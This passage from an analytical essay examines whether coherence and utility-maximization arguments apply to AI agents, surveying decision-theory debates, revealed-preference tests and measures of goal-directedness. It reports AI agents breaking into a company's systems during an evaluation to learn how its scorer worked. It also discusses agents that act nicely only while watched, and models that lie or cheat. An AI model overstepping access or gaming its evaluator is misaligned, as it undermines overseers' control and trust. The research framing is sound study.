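Rewording the question lowered β for Qwen 3 (14B) from 0.0033 to 0.0021. The original prompt used the words "options" and "choose", while the new one referred to "comparing" portfolios and used "select". One portfolio might have a 3 percent return and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another a 10 percent return and a standard deviation of 50 percent. With the label effect removed, the estimates imply that the model would pick the safer portfolio 68 percent of the time under the original wording,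 but the riskier one 74 percent of the time under the new wording. Both attitudes to risk would fit one utility function if wording were part of the outcome, but otherwise the model's priorities depend on which synonyms the prompt uses.

These results come from answers given without reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the smaller models explain their reasoning first, the label effect grew in all four, and in one it switched to favoring B. But training can reduce the label effect. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two chosen attitudes to risk while penalizing it for favoring a label, and its reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both cases.

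## What could justify assuming that an agent cares about these outcomes

Buchanan and Foster left the labels A and B out of the outcome because a label doesn't change what an investor earns. But a language model doesn't earn the returns, so a tester needs some other reason to think the model cares about return and risk. People who defend coherence arguments have appealed to the agent's training, the limited resources it spends, and internal preferences that its behavior may not reveal.

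### What training removes

Yudkowsky appealed to training in a comment on Shah's post, which he thought had missed how the argument works. He took the case of an AI system with circular preferences like the fruit trader's, and wrote that almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later results will give lower scores to strategies that go in circles. Natural selection works against them too, which he thinks is why most organisms behave in daily life as if they had ranked desires. To the objection that a system could have an infinitely strong preference for histories that contain circular trades, he replied that reinforcement learning would eliminate such preferences, along with any preference for wasting energy by running around.

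This is a prediction about which agents training produces, so it doesn't conflict with Shah's construction. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah already agreed that nobody would build an intelligent robot that only twitches. He called that an empirical fact about the people who build agents, which doesn't follow from the theorems.

In a simple model, the prediction depends on whether training penalizes the lost pennies. Suppose a system starts out as likely as not to go round the fruit circle when it gets the chance. Each time the chance comes up in training, the three lost pennies lower its grade, and the odds of circling fall by 3 percent. After 227 chances, the odds are below one in a thousand. But the odds don't change if the grade doesn't count pennies or if the circle never comes up in training.

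Training on results is also only part of what shapes a language model. The model first learns to predict human text, and nobody grades the results of its choices at that stage. *Foom & Doom 2*, a forum post about the difficulty of making AI safe, offers a guess at how likely a model is to prove a hard mathematical result after each stage of training. The chance might be 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after learning to predict text, 1 percent after training on feedback about its answers, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In that last stage, an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, determines the reward.

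On these made-up figures, predicting text multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and all later training multiplies it by 300. The post infers that later training mostly favors some patterns a model learned from text over others, though it adds that this may change if developers do much more training on verifiable rewards. If the inference is correct, a model could keep habits from human writing, including inconsistent ones, wherever later training didn't penalize them.

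Selection therefore justifies leaving a feature out of the outcome if pursuing it would have lowered the agent's grade in training. This applies to the fruit trader's pleasure in having gone round the circle, but not to a habit that wouldn't have affected the grade, such as taking the first of two equally good flights. To check whether training has removed a preference, the tester can offer choices like those in training and see whether the agent still accepts a worse result to get the feature. She should then offer choices unlike those in training, since the preference might have survived there.

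### The premise about results

A commenter replied to Yudkowsky that his argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about how things turn out, which needs to be justified. The second is that a very competent agent of this kind will seek things like power and money, which are useful for almost any goal. Coherence doesn't establish the first part, because an agent could want to avoid all planning and just act at random. It would have no use for power, however competently it satisfied that desire.

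The commenter accepts that training could give us a reason to assume that an agent cares about these outcomes, and that developers already train AI systems this way when they use verifiable rewards. The commenter expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about results. But no theorem guarantees this, and the commenter thinks that gives people trying to make AI safe an opportunity.

Part of the disagreement is about what "coherence arguments" means. Another participant wanted the term to cover the whole family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's claim about training, while the commenter wanted to reserve it for the step from "this agent is good at steering towards results" to "this agent acts like a utility maximizer". A tester can accept either usage, but the claim about training is the one she has to check for each system, by finding out what its developers rewarded.

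As evidence, Yudkowsky cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents broke into the company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. He argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to manage it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that they chose many of their steps to bring about a later result. It is less clear which result they cared about, because an agent could study the scorer either to get a high score or to complete the task.

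The commenter illustrated the missing premise with a pretend stock market in a high school. The pupils don't care how much fake money they end up with, only that the ticker shows their favorite funny numbers, such as 69 or 666. They therefore won't bother to take the many arbitrage opportunities, which are chances to make a riskless profit from inconsistent prices. Someone replied that these pupils will quickly run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade coherently. On this view, markets tend to become more coherent even if nobody in them wants to be coherent.

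Suppose a pupil starts with $1,000 and each share is worth $60. To make the ticker show 69 as a joke, she has to buy ten shares at $69. She then sells them at $60, so each joke costs her $90. After four jokes she has $640, which is less than the $690 she needs for a fifth. But if the teacher gives everyone a fresh $1,000 each morning, she can keep going all year. Even when she can't afford another joke, she still wants to see 69 on the ticker.

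The rejoinder explains why prices might become coherent, but not why any particular pupil would. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger than the one about the market, because training is more like a teacher who changes what the pupils want. But his argument still depends on the teacher grading them on money. The pupil's trades look like a mistake if a tester defines outcomes as amounts of fake money, but if outcomes are the numbers on the ticker, she is paying for something she wants.

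### Limited resources

Wentworth's appeal to limited resources seems to let a tester detect waste without knowing how developers trained the agent. Suppose the flight agent pays $100 extra on Monday to save Dr Lee an hour, but on Tuesday it refuses to pay $20 extra to save an hour. If it had refused on Monday and paid on Tuesday, Dr Lee would have saved the same amount of time for $80 less, so the tester doesn't need to know what the agent thinks an hour is worth to detect the waste.

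But she does have to assume that an hour on Monday is the same as an hour on Tuesday, and that only the total cost matters. The resource argument leaves out who received the money, when the agent spent it, and how it felt about the purchase. In his exchange with Wentworth, Shah stated two conditions for this. The agent must not care how it uses the resources, but it must care about other things they can affect.

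Shah also pointed out that no theorem rules out giving someone an unlimited amount of money for nothing. You might think the other person shares your goals and would spend the money better than you would. Or you might value their happiness and think an unconditional gift is the best way to increase it. In both cases, a tester who counted dollars would record an enormous loss, even though you didn't consider it a loss.

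A tester can check whether an agent cares who gets the money by offering it the same seat on the same flight from two agencies, one of which charges $20 more. If the agent keeps choosing the more expensive agency, it might want that agency to have the money, or it might trust that agency more. The tester can then tell the agent that one company owns both agencies and guarantees both tickets. If the agent still pays the extra $20, the tester should look for a preference about the agency itself or a habit such as picking a familiar name.

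The other condition fails for the twitching robot, which can't use money to get anything it wants. To test whether the flight agent meets this condition, she can vary the budget and the prices. An agent that makes the same bookings with $500 as with $5,000, and pays any price up to its limit for a slightly earlier arrival, isn't trying to save money, so its spending shows little about whether its preferences over flights are consistent.

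Wentworth thought that even a failed prediction about his bacterium would reveal something about it or about the selection pressures on it. Those pressures give us good reason to expect bacteria to conserve energy, since the ones that ran out left fewer descendants. An AI agent may use money, computing time and its user's patience, but its training may never have penalized wasting any of them. To know which resource the agent conserves, the tester has to examine its training or measure how it responds to scarcity.

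### Preferences inside the agent

Grace has two objections to Shah's argument. She argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behavior, because it may still make some behavior less likely. She also argues that being able to describe an agent's behavior as coherent doesn't show that the agent is coherent, because that depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs.

She imagines a twitching creature called Alex whose preferences conflict and don't favor this particular series of twitches. If Alex can notice and correct the conflict, Alex will do so and start behaving differently. An observer using Shah's utility function would have seen nothing wrong beforehand and would not have expected the change.

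A more realistic example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than the basic price, and can't attend the classes. The program may just like agreeing to things, in which case it got what it wanted. But suppose it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these aims differently in different comparisons. Grace argues that its preference for money then gives it a reason to change.

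She describes two couples sitting in parked cars to show that internal preferences can differ when behavior is the same. One couple is enjoying the rest. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other decide. The second couple will probably settle the argument eventually and drive off.

This approach would exclude whatever the agent doesn't really care about, but it doesn't tell the tester in advance which features those are. Grace accepts that an agent might value a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. If those are its real preferences, it isn't incoherent and has no internal reason to change, though its owner may have a reason to want it changed. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better.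 In that case, the reason for ignoring the day of the week comes from what the owner wants.

Ngo objected that Grace never says what internal preferences are. In a footnote, she suggests that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this defines preferences by behavior again, so Shah's construction still applies. He thinks we still need an account of what it would mean for a real agent to be a coherent utility maximizer before we can say how likely such agents are.

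Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. Health points clearly have something to do with health, and we could prove theorems about them in games. But a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. A commenter replied that proving doctors should triage as if patients had health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that this could help doctors set priorities, but he thought people who design AI systems in terms of utility are making the same mistake as the doctor designing the liver.

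The theorems don't support Grace's claim about Alex. Bushnaq argues in a forum comment that decision theory lacks even the vocabulary for questions about the algorithms an agent uses to make decisions. Grace's claim therefore needs support from psychology or from research on how AI systems work internally.

Still, a tester can learn something about a conflict before anyone has defined preferences. She could ask what one of the partners in the car would do if the other went home. A partner who would immediately set off for the mountain wasn't parked there to rest. Ngo would be right to say that this is more behavior, and the test assumes that the mountain is the same outcome whether or not the other partner comes. But it supports a prediction about the couple that nobody could make from watching the parked car.

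Grace claims that incoherent agents tend to reform, and a tester can also check whether the conditions for this hold. According to AI Impacts, an agent will change itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, risks losing enough to make the problem a priority, wants to become coherent because of that risk, and is able to alter its preferences. The third condition might not hold, because an agent that has just paid for a series of trades that left it with what it started with could reason that each trade was good, so losing the money must be good too.

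For the gym program, the tester could point out the extra dollar, offer to restore the $5 membership for free, and let the program write a rule for future purchases. If it restores the membership and avoids similar deals from then on, this supports the claim that it wanted its user to have the money. If it refuses, it may like agreeing to things, or one of the four conditions may not hold. The tester could distinguish these explanations by offering a deal that raises the price and adds nothing, which a program that likes agreeing should accept. People may also be slow to reform even when they can recognize the problem. Grace mentions that humans are still insistently incoherent about the Allais lotteries after hundreds of thousands of years.

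### A model trained on results and on rules

These approaches can give different answers for a model whose developers reward both success and good conduct. Suppose an automatic check rewards the flight agent whenever Dr Lee gets a cheap seat and arrives on time. Reviewers also read some of its messages and penalize it for lying to airlines. A tester offers it a $300 fare and a $200 fare. In one version of the test anyone can buy the cheaper fare, but in the others it is a student fare, and Dr Lee isn't a student, so the agent would have to lie to get it.

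| The $200 fare | If the agent cares only about price | If it also cares about honesty | If it also cares about avoiding penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | Takes it | Takes it | Takes it |
| For students, and a reviewer will read the messages | Takes it | Pays $300 | Pays $300 |
| For students, and nobody will read the messages | Takes it | Pays $300 | Takes it |

If outcomes consist only of the flight and its price, the honest agent's preferences are inconsistent, because it prefers $200 to $300 in the first row and $300 to $200 in the others. Describing outcomes this way would be justified if the agent had been selected for finding cheap seats, but the reviewers penalized lies. This gives the tester a reason to include lying in the outcome, even though a lie is part of the history and may not show in the final booking. Yudkowsky's point about circles still holds, because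 neither the check nor the reviewers reward the agent for repeatedly buying and cancelling the same ticket.

She can't tell from the training alone whether the agent cares about lying or about the reviewer. *Foom & Doom 2* makes a similar point about training on human feedback. Reviewers select for behavior that looks nice, but they can't distinguish an agent that will stay nice from one that will turn on people when it gets the chance, so both become more common. The post predicts that training on verifiable rewards will favor the second kind, because such training rewards success by any means. The prediction rests partly on general arguments and partly on users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more, and the post calls its picture of the proportions oversimplified. The third row of the table is a small test of the difference, provided the agent believes nobody will read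 its messages.

Under the resource argument, the extra $100 the honest agent spends is waste. But the agent cares how it saves money, so Shah's first condition clearly fails. The tester can see that the agent isn't careless with money in general, because it takes the cheaper fare whenever it can do so honestly.

A coherence test can still rule out some behavior when its outcomes include whether the agent lied. Suppose the tester assumes that a bigger saving is always better and that one lie about a student fare is as bad as another. She offers savings of $50, $100, $150, $200 and $250 in return for a lie. There are 32 possible sets of answers, but only six fit her assumptions: the agent can refuse every time, or lie for all savings above some amount. If it lies to save $100 but refuses to lie to save $200, either its preferences are inconsistent or she has left out something it cares about.

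An agent that pays $300 might have a settled preference for honesty, or it might have two competing processes, one favoring the cheap fare and the other favoring the rule. The tester can check by showing the agent its past bookings and asking it to set a policy on student fares for the next month. She asks several times, sometimes mentioning the budget first and sometimes the airline's rules. If the agent always chooses the policy it has been following, she has some reason to treat honesty as one of its preferences. If its choice changes with the order of the reminders, she can't assume that a stable preference explains the bookings.

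## How to measure what a coherence test rules out

If an agent tossed a coin to answer each of the five offers to lie about a student fare, its answers would fit the tester's assumptions 6 times out of 32, or about 19 percent of the time. The tester can calculate this random pass rate for any coherence test. The higher it is, the less she learns when an agent passes.

If a test compares n options in all possible pairs and doesn't allow ties, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs with two possible answers each, which makes 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible sets of answers. Each ranking of the options produces a different set, and there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 rankings. The random pass rate is therefore n! / 2^(n(n − 1)/2).

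| Options | Pairs | Possible sets of answers | Sets that fit a ranking | Random pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

These figures assume that the tester asks about every pair. Suppose she instead arranges ten options in a ring and asks only about neighbors. She still asks ten questions, as many as in the full test of five options, but only two of the 1,024 possible sets of answers form a cycle, one in each direction around the ring, so a random chooser passes 99.8 percent of the time.

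Allowing errors also raises the rate at which random choices pass a test. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which studies whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time, reports rates for its tests that range from 43 percent to about one in ten million. For one test, allowing two errors raises the rate from 0.05 percent to 1.4 percent.

### Shopping at random

Economists have the same problem when they test whether a shopper's purchases fit a utility function. Suppose a shopper spends $12 a week on apples and bread. In week 1 an apple costs $3 and a loaf $4, and in week 2 the prices are swapped. She buys three loaves in week 1 and three apples in week 2. In each week, she could have bought the other week's food for $9.

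If a shopper could have afforded what she bought in another week but chose something else, economists say she revealed a preference for what she chose. The preference is strict if the other purchase would have cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from purchase A to purchase B, she has not revealed a strict preference for B over A. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes GARP as a ban on cycles. This shopper violates it with a two-step cycle.

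Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, says that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains them. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state an equivalent condition that a computer can check. There must be a utility U and a positive number λ for each week such that, for any weeks i and j,

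Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ × (cost of purchase i at week j's prices − amount spent in week j)

Here λⱼ is the value of an extra dollar in week j. For the shopper, the condition requires U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no utility function fits.

The theorem can rule out some behavior because it restricts both the outcomes and the utility function. An outcome is a quantity of apples and bread, regardless of the week or the prices. The utility function must be one where having more could always make the shopper better off. Without that condition, a function that gave every purchase the same utility would explain anything she did.

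Economists measure how much GARP rules out by imagining a shopper who chooses at random. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this idea to Gary Becker in 1962 and credits Bronars (1987) with using it to measure how often a test would detect violations. In the example, a random shopper violates GARP only if she buys more loaves than apples in week 1 and more apples than loaves in week 2. If she is equally likely to pick any way of spending the $12, each of these has a probability of 3/7. She therefore violates GARP with probability 9/49 and passes with probability 40/49, or 82 percent. Crawford and Tian's own illustration with two goods has the same pass rate.

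A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how serious a violation is or how close an agent came to one. Afriat proposed an efficiency index, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains as part of its proposal to evaluate AI systems with his theorem. Under this index, a preference counts as revealed only if the other purchase would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest e at which the violations disappear (strictly, the limit of such values). For the shopper with three loaves and three apples, it is 9/12 = 0.75, so by this measure she wasted up to a quarter of her money.

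The Afriat Power Index measures how much the budgets of a shopper who passes would have to change to produce a violation. Suppose she buys 2 apples and 1.5 loaves in week 1, and 1.5 apples and 2 loaves in week 2. Each purchase would have cost $12.50 in the other week, so raising both budgets by just over 4 percent would produce a violation. If she buys only apples in week 1 and only bread in week 2, the required increase is 33 percent. The prices were therefore much better suited to detecting a violation by a shopper who buys both goods each week.

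### Selten's measure

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that when data satisfy GARP, it is hard to know whether this is a triumph for economic theory or a sign that almost anything would have passed. They use a measure of predictive success by the economist Reinhard Selten:

m = r − a

Here r is the share of observations that fit the theory and a is the share of possible behaviors that would fit it. A score near 1 means the theory rules out almost everything except what people do. If choices are random, the score is about 0. A theory that rules out very little but fits almost none of the observations scores close to −1.

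If 95 of 100 shoppers satisfy GARP in the two-week test, the score is 0.95 − 0.82 = 0.13. If 60 of 100 AI agents give answers about five flights that fit a ranking, the score is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. The agents' pass rate is lower, but it is much better evidence that a ranking explains most of the choices. If a tester uses Shah's construction, every agent passes and every possible behavior would too, so the score is always 1 − 1 = 0.

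She can also use Selten's measure to compare ways of describing outcomes. In the test that offers three flights in pairs, with and without the full stop after "Dr", suppose the agent reverses its ranking of the flights when the full stop is missing.

| What distinguishes outcomes | Does the agent pass? | Share of answers that would pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight | No | 6/64 | −0.09 |
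| The flight and the full stop | Yes | 36/64 | 0.44 |
| The flight, the full stop and the alternative flight | Yes | 64/64 | 0 |

The description with the full stop does best because it explains the agent's bookings and still rules out 28 sets of answers.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) uses a version of Selten's measure that replaces passing and failing with Afriat's efficiency index. The score is the agent's index minus the average index of random choices. OpenAI's model and human subjects got similar scores, between 0.24 and 0.29.

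### More goods, less content

Crawford and Tian prove that if the number of weeks in a shopping test stays fixed, the random pass rate approaches 100 percent as the number of goods grows, even though the shopper has more to compare. The share of possible behavior that GARP rules out shrinks exponentially. Their proof assumes that relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying across goods.

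A random shopper hardly ever completes a cycle of revealed preferences, because she hardly ever concentrates her spending enough. At some step in any cycle, the later purchase was affordable even though goods were, on a simple average, more expensive relative to the budget. That is possible only if the purchase was concentrated on goods that happened to be cheap at that step. But almost all ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread the money thinly, just as almost all long series of coin tosses come out close to half heads.

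The effect is large even for a short shopping list. Crawford and Tian based the variation in their simulated prices on nearly a million purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten shopping trips, random choices pass the test more than 90 percent of the time by nine goods and more than 95 percent by eleven. With fifty trips, the pass rate reaches 95 percent by twenty goods.

A stronger assumption about preferences can restore much of the test's ability to rule out behavior. Suppose the tester assumes that goods fall into groups, such as fruit and drinks, and that the shopper's preferences among fruits don't depend on what she drinks. With 24 goods and ten trips, the random pass rate is 99.96 percent without groups. It falls to at most 73 percent with three groups of eight, and to at most 7 percent with six groups of four. If utilities must also add up across groups, the last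 figure drops to 0.5 percent. But the tester has to decide which goods belong together, and a shopper with consistent preferences could fail if, for example, she likes lemonade only with strawberries.

Choosing budgets carefully may not make a coherence test stricter. In one experimental design, the tester sets each new budget so that the shopper can just afford her previous purchase. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with ten goods, a random shopper passes the test 97 percent of the time under this design, compared with 77 percent when the budgets don't depend on her choices. The adjustment can move a budget so far that it hardly crosses the others.

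These rates also depend on what counts as random. Suppose a shopper spends her whole budget each week on one item, picked at random from a thousand. She violates GARP over two weeks if the item she bought in week 1 was cheaper in week 2 and the item she bought in week 2 was cheaper in week 1. If every item is equally likely to be cheaper in either week, this happens about a quarter of the time, and adding more items barely changes the rate. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* addresses this problem with a check that draws random choices from those subjects actually made rather than from all possible ones.

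### Scoring goals that exclude actions

A pass rate shows how much a test rules out, but not which goal an agent has or how strongly its behavior points to that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

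The tester picks a decision, such as which way a mouse turns, and a target, such as whether it gets some cheese. She also picks a utility function over the target. The function implies a range of predictions, one for each level of competence β:

P(action) = exp(β × expected utility of the action) / (sum of the same expression over all available actions)

At β = 0 the predicted mouse moves at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more reliably. This policy is the most random (maximum-entropy) one that achieves a given expected utility, so using it adds the fewest other assumptions about the mouse.

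MEG measures how much better the most accurate of these predictions does than a uniform guess:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the tester averages over what the mouse actually does. If the mouse makes several decisions, she adds up their contributions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell where it is. It goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best prediction has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8 for the right direction. The score is

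0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum for one choice between two actions. We can compare the scores of different mice for different targets, letting the tester pick the utility function that predicts each mouse best:

| The mouse | Target: whether it gets the cheese | Target: which side it ends up on | Target: where the cheese was and which way it went |
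|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, every mouse with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score because, as in Shah's construction, the utility function can reward whatever the mouse does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the tester choose targets that leave out the agent's own actions. When the target is the cheese, the mouse that always goes left scores 0, even though it gets the cheese half the time.

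A target can reveal actions even if it doesn't name them. Suppose the tester replaces "which way it went" in the last column with "whether it got the cheese". The scores don't change, because anyone who knows where the cheese was and whether the mouse got it can work out which way the mouse went. A log file that records an AI agent's every command would have the same effect if the tester counted it as part of the world state.

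The twitching robot scores 0 for any target that its twitches can't affect, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that the same holds for agents in general. An agent that can't affect a target scores 0 whether it doesn't care about the target or would pursue it if it could. For example, a mouse in a cage scores 0 for cheese outside.

They also tested the measure in a simulated grid where an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. Scores fell towards 0 as they made the agent act more randomly. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, using an agent that always acted optimally. The score for reaching the goal area fell, since more policies do well when the goal is easy. The score stayed higher when an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function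 that rewarded only those squares predicted its path more precisely than the one the experimenters had given it.

The tester still chooses the target and how finely to describe it. If she leaves out what the agent cares about, the agent's score may be misleadingly low. She must also be able to run other policies in the agent's environment. The score applies only to the situations she observes. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is always under a lamp would score equally well for cheese and for lamps until it was tested with the two in different places.

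### Penalizing complicated goals

The tester could allow every utility function but penalize complicated ones, instead of excluding actions. MacDermott and colleagues mention this alternative in a footnote. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the theory of AI agents, has proposed a definition of this kind. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), her definition weighs a policy's success at maximizing a utility function against the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

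Limiting the length of the program that describes a utility function can make a test very demanding. Suppose an agent answers twenty yes-or-no questions, so there are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. Only 1,023 programs have nine or fewer binary digits. If each program describes a utility function that only one set of answers maximizes, at most 0.1 percent of the possible sets can pass. The tester has to require that only the agent's answers maximize the function, because a function that gives every outcome the same utility is very short, and every agent maximizes it.

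The penalty works well against an agent that follows a long list of randomly generated actions, since its utility function has to contain the list. It doesn't exclude the twitching robot, because "one point for each twitch" is a simpler goal than "get Dr Lee to Boston cheaply", which requires a description of Boston, money and Dr Lee. MEG gives the twitching robot a score of 0 once the tester chooses targets outside its body. But leaving actions out of the targets may hide a simple goal about the agent's own behavior, such as never telling a lie.

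The length of a description also depends on the language. English has the words "morning" and "evening" for flights. Another language could call a flight "dotted" if it is a morning flight and the request has a full stop after "Dr", or if it is an evening flight and the request has no full stop. It could call all other flights "plain". The agent that changes its booking with the full stop always books dotted flights, so one word describes its goal. An agent that always books morning flights needs a longer description in this language, because it books dotted flights when there is a full stop and plain ones when there isn't.

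This effect is limited. A program that translates one language into another can be put in front of any description, so the lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. A difference of a thousand digits hardly matters for a utility function that takes a million digits to describe, but it can change which of two short goals has the shorter description, and short goals are the ones a penalty favors. In any language, at most 1,023 sets of answers to the twenty-question test can pass, but the language determines which ones.

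Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general, because no method can always find the shortest program. Xu and Rivera therefore use a cruder standard of simplicity. They treat a reward function as simple if it is sparse, meaning that it gives rewards in only a few places.

### Sampling rewards

Even when every policy is optimal for some reward, some policies are optimal for many more rewards than others. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, turn this difference into a measure of coherence. They imagine drawing a policy in two ways. One is to pick it at random from all policies. The other is to pick a reward function at random and then a policy that is optimal for it. A policy's coherence is the ratio of the probabilities:

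C(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

A score of 1 means that sampling rewards makes the policy neither more nor less likely. The measure therefore suits Grace's claim that coherence can make some behavior less likely without ruling it out.

We can calculate the scores for the agent that moves between two rooms. It has four policies, so choosing one at random gives each a probability of 1/4. Suppose the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and the tester draws each reward independently from the same range. She can attach the rewards to the two rooms or to the four possible moves, counting staying put as a move.

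| Policy | Rewards for rooms | Rewards for moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to room 0 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Always go to room 1 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1.17 |
| Always stay put | 0 | about 0 |

If the rewards are for rooms, one room is almost certainly better and the agent should always go there. If they are for moves, switching back and forth is best whenever the two switching rewards average more than the reward for staying in either room. The probability of this is 7/24, so the ratio is 7/24 ÷ 1/4 = 1.17. An agent that switches forever is thus either completely incoherent or slightly more coherent than average, depending on the outcomes the tester chose.

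In larger environments, the probabilities are too hard to calculate directly. Xu, Ngo and Soto generate equal numbers of policies each way and train a program, called a classifier, to predict which way produced each one. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a sampled reward, the policy's coherence is p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.8 gives a coherence of 4.

They tried this with sparse rewards on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always choose to stay where it was. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed put forever. Policies that came from rewards did so less often, and they tended to reach states with more ways out. When the effects of actions were chosen at random, the clues were much weaker. In one such environment, they drew 10,000 reward functions, and the most common optimal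 policy came up no more than three times. A coherence test in that environment would have had almost nothing to detect, even with the same definition of coherence.

*Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a follow-up post, applied the method to a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers passengers. The classifier learned to distinguish 50 policies trained with rewards only at the end of a trip from 50 trained with rewards scattered everywhere. Its ratings also matched expectations for several new kinds of policy, including ones damaged by changing 70 or 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. But when the experimenters trained taxis on the normal task for more than 10,000 episodes, the ratings began to fall. The classifier had learned from policies trained for only 1,000 episodes, so it may have learned signs of a particular amount of training as well as signs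 of coherence.

The post also describes an experiment in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The pole's position varies continuously, so the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Sparse and scattered rewards look alike here because each state the agent visits has some random reward. The post suggests grouping similar positions together, but the tester would again have to decide which differences count.

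Xu and Rivera extended the idea to a language model, Llama 2 (7B). They trained some copies on every token of the answers to mathematics problems and others on only one or ten tokens per answer. A classifier could distinguish the copies by their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the kind of training leaves a trace, but linking that trace to goals requires an analogy between training on few tokens and pursuing rare rewards, and a model trained on one token per answer is still learning to copy the answer.

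### Whether such a measure can be objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They ask whether a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. For every goal a tester proposes, there is another with one more condition. They also object that measures such as MEG treat the rest of the world as if it didn't respond to the agent. For example, if two mice compete for the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff.

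Every score depends on the tester's description, but two testers who agree on the target, the situations and the utility functions will calculate the same MEG for the same mouse. Testers can settle some disagreements about the target by changing the situation. If one thinks the mouse wants cheese and the other thinks it just wants food, they can put cheese on one side and bread on the other.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal. It first tests the abilities a task requires, such as judging the height of a block, and then gives the model the whole task, such as building a tower of blocks. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and 1 means it made full use of its abilities. A model that measures blocks badly can therefore still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has. The tester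 has to identify the right abilities, and a score above 1 would show that she had underestimated them.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes the environment in controlled ways, gives the agent tasks with several goals, and looks for signs of the goals in the model's internal activity.

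## What coherence tests of language models assumed and found

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to measure capability, made choices with fewer cycles. Work of this kind has also found preferences that developers hadn't intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

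The fit doesn't require perfect consistency. Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which each outcome has a utility plus some random noise each time the language model considers it. The language model chooses whichever outcome has the higher total at that moment. In the simplest version, all outcomes are equally noisy, and

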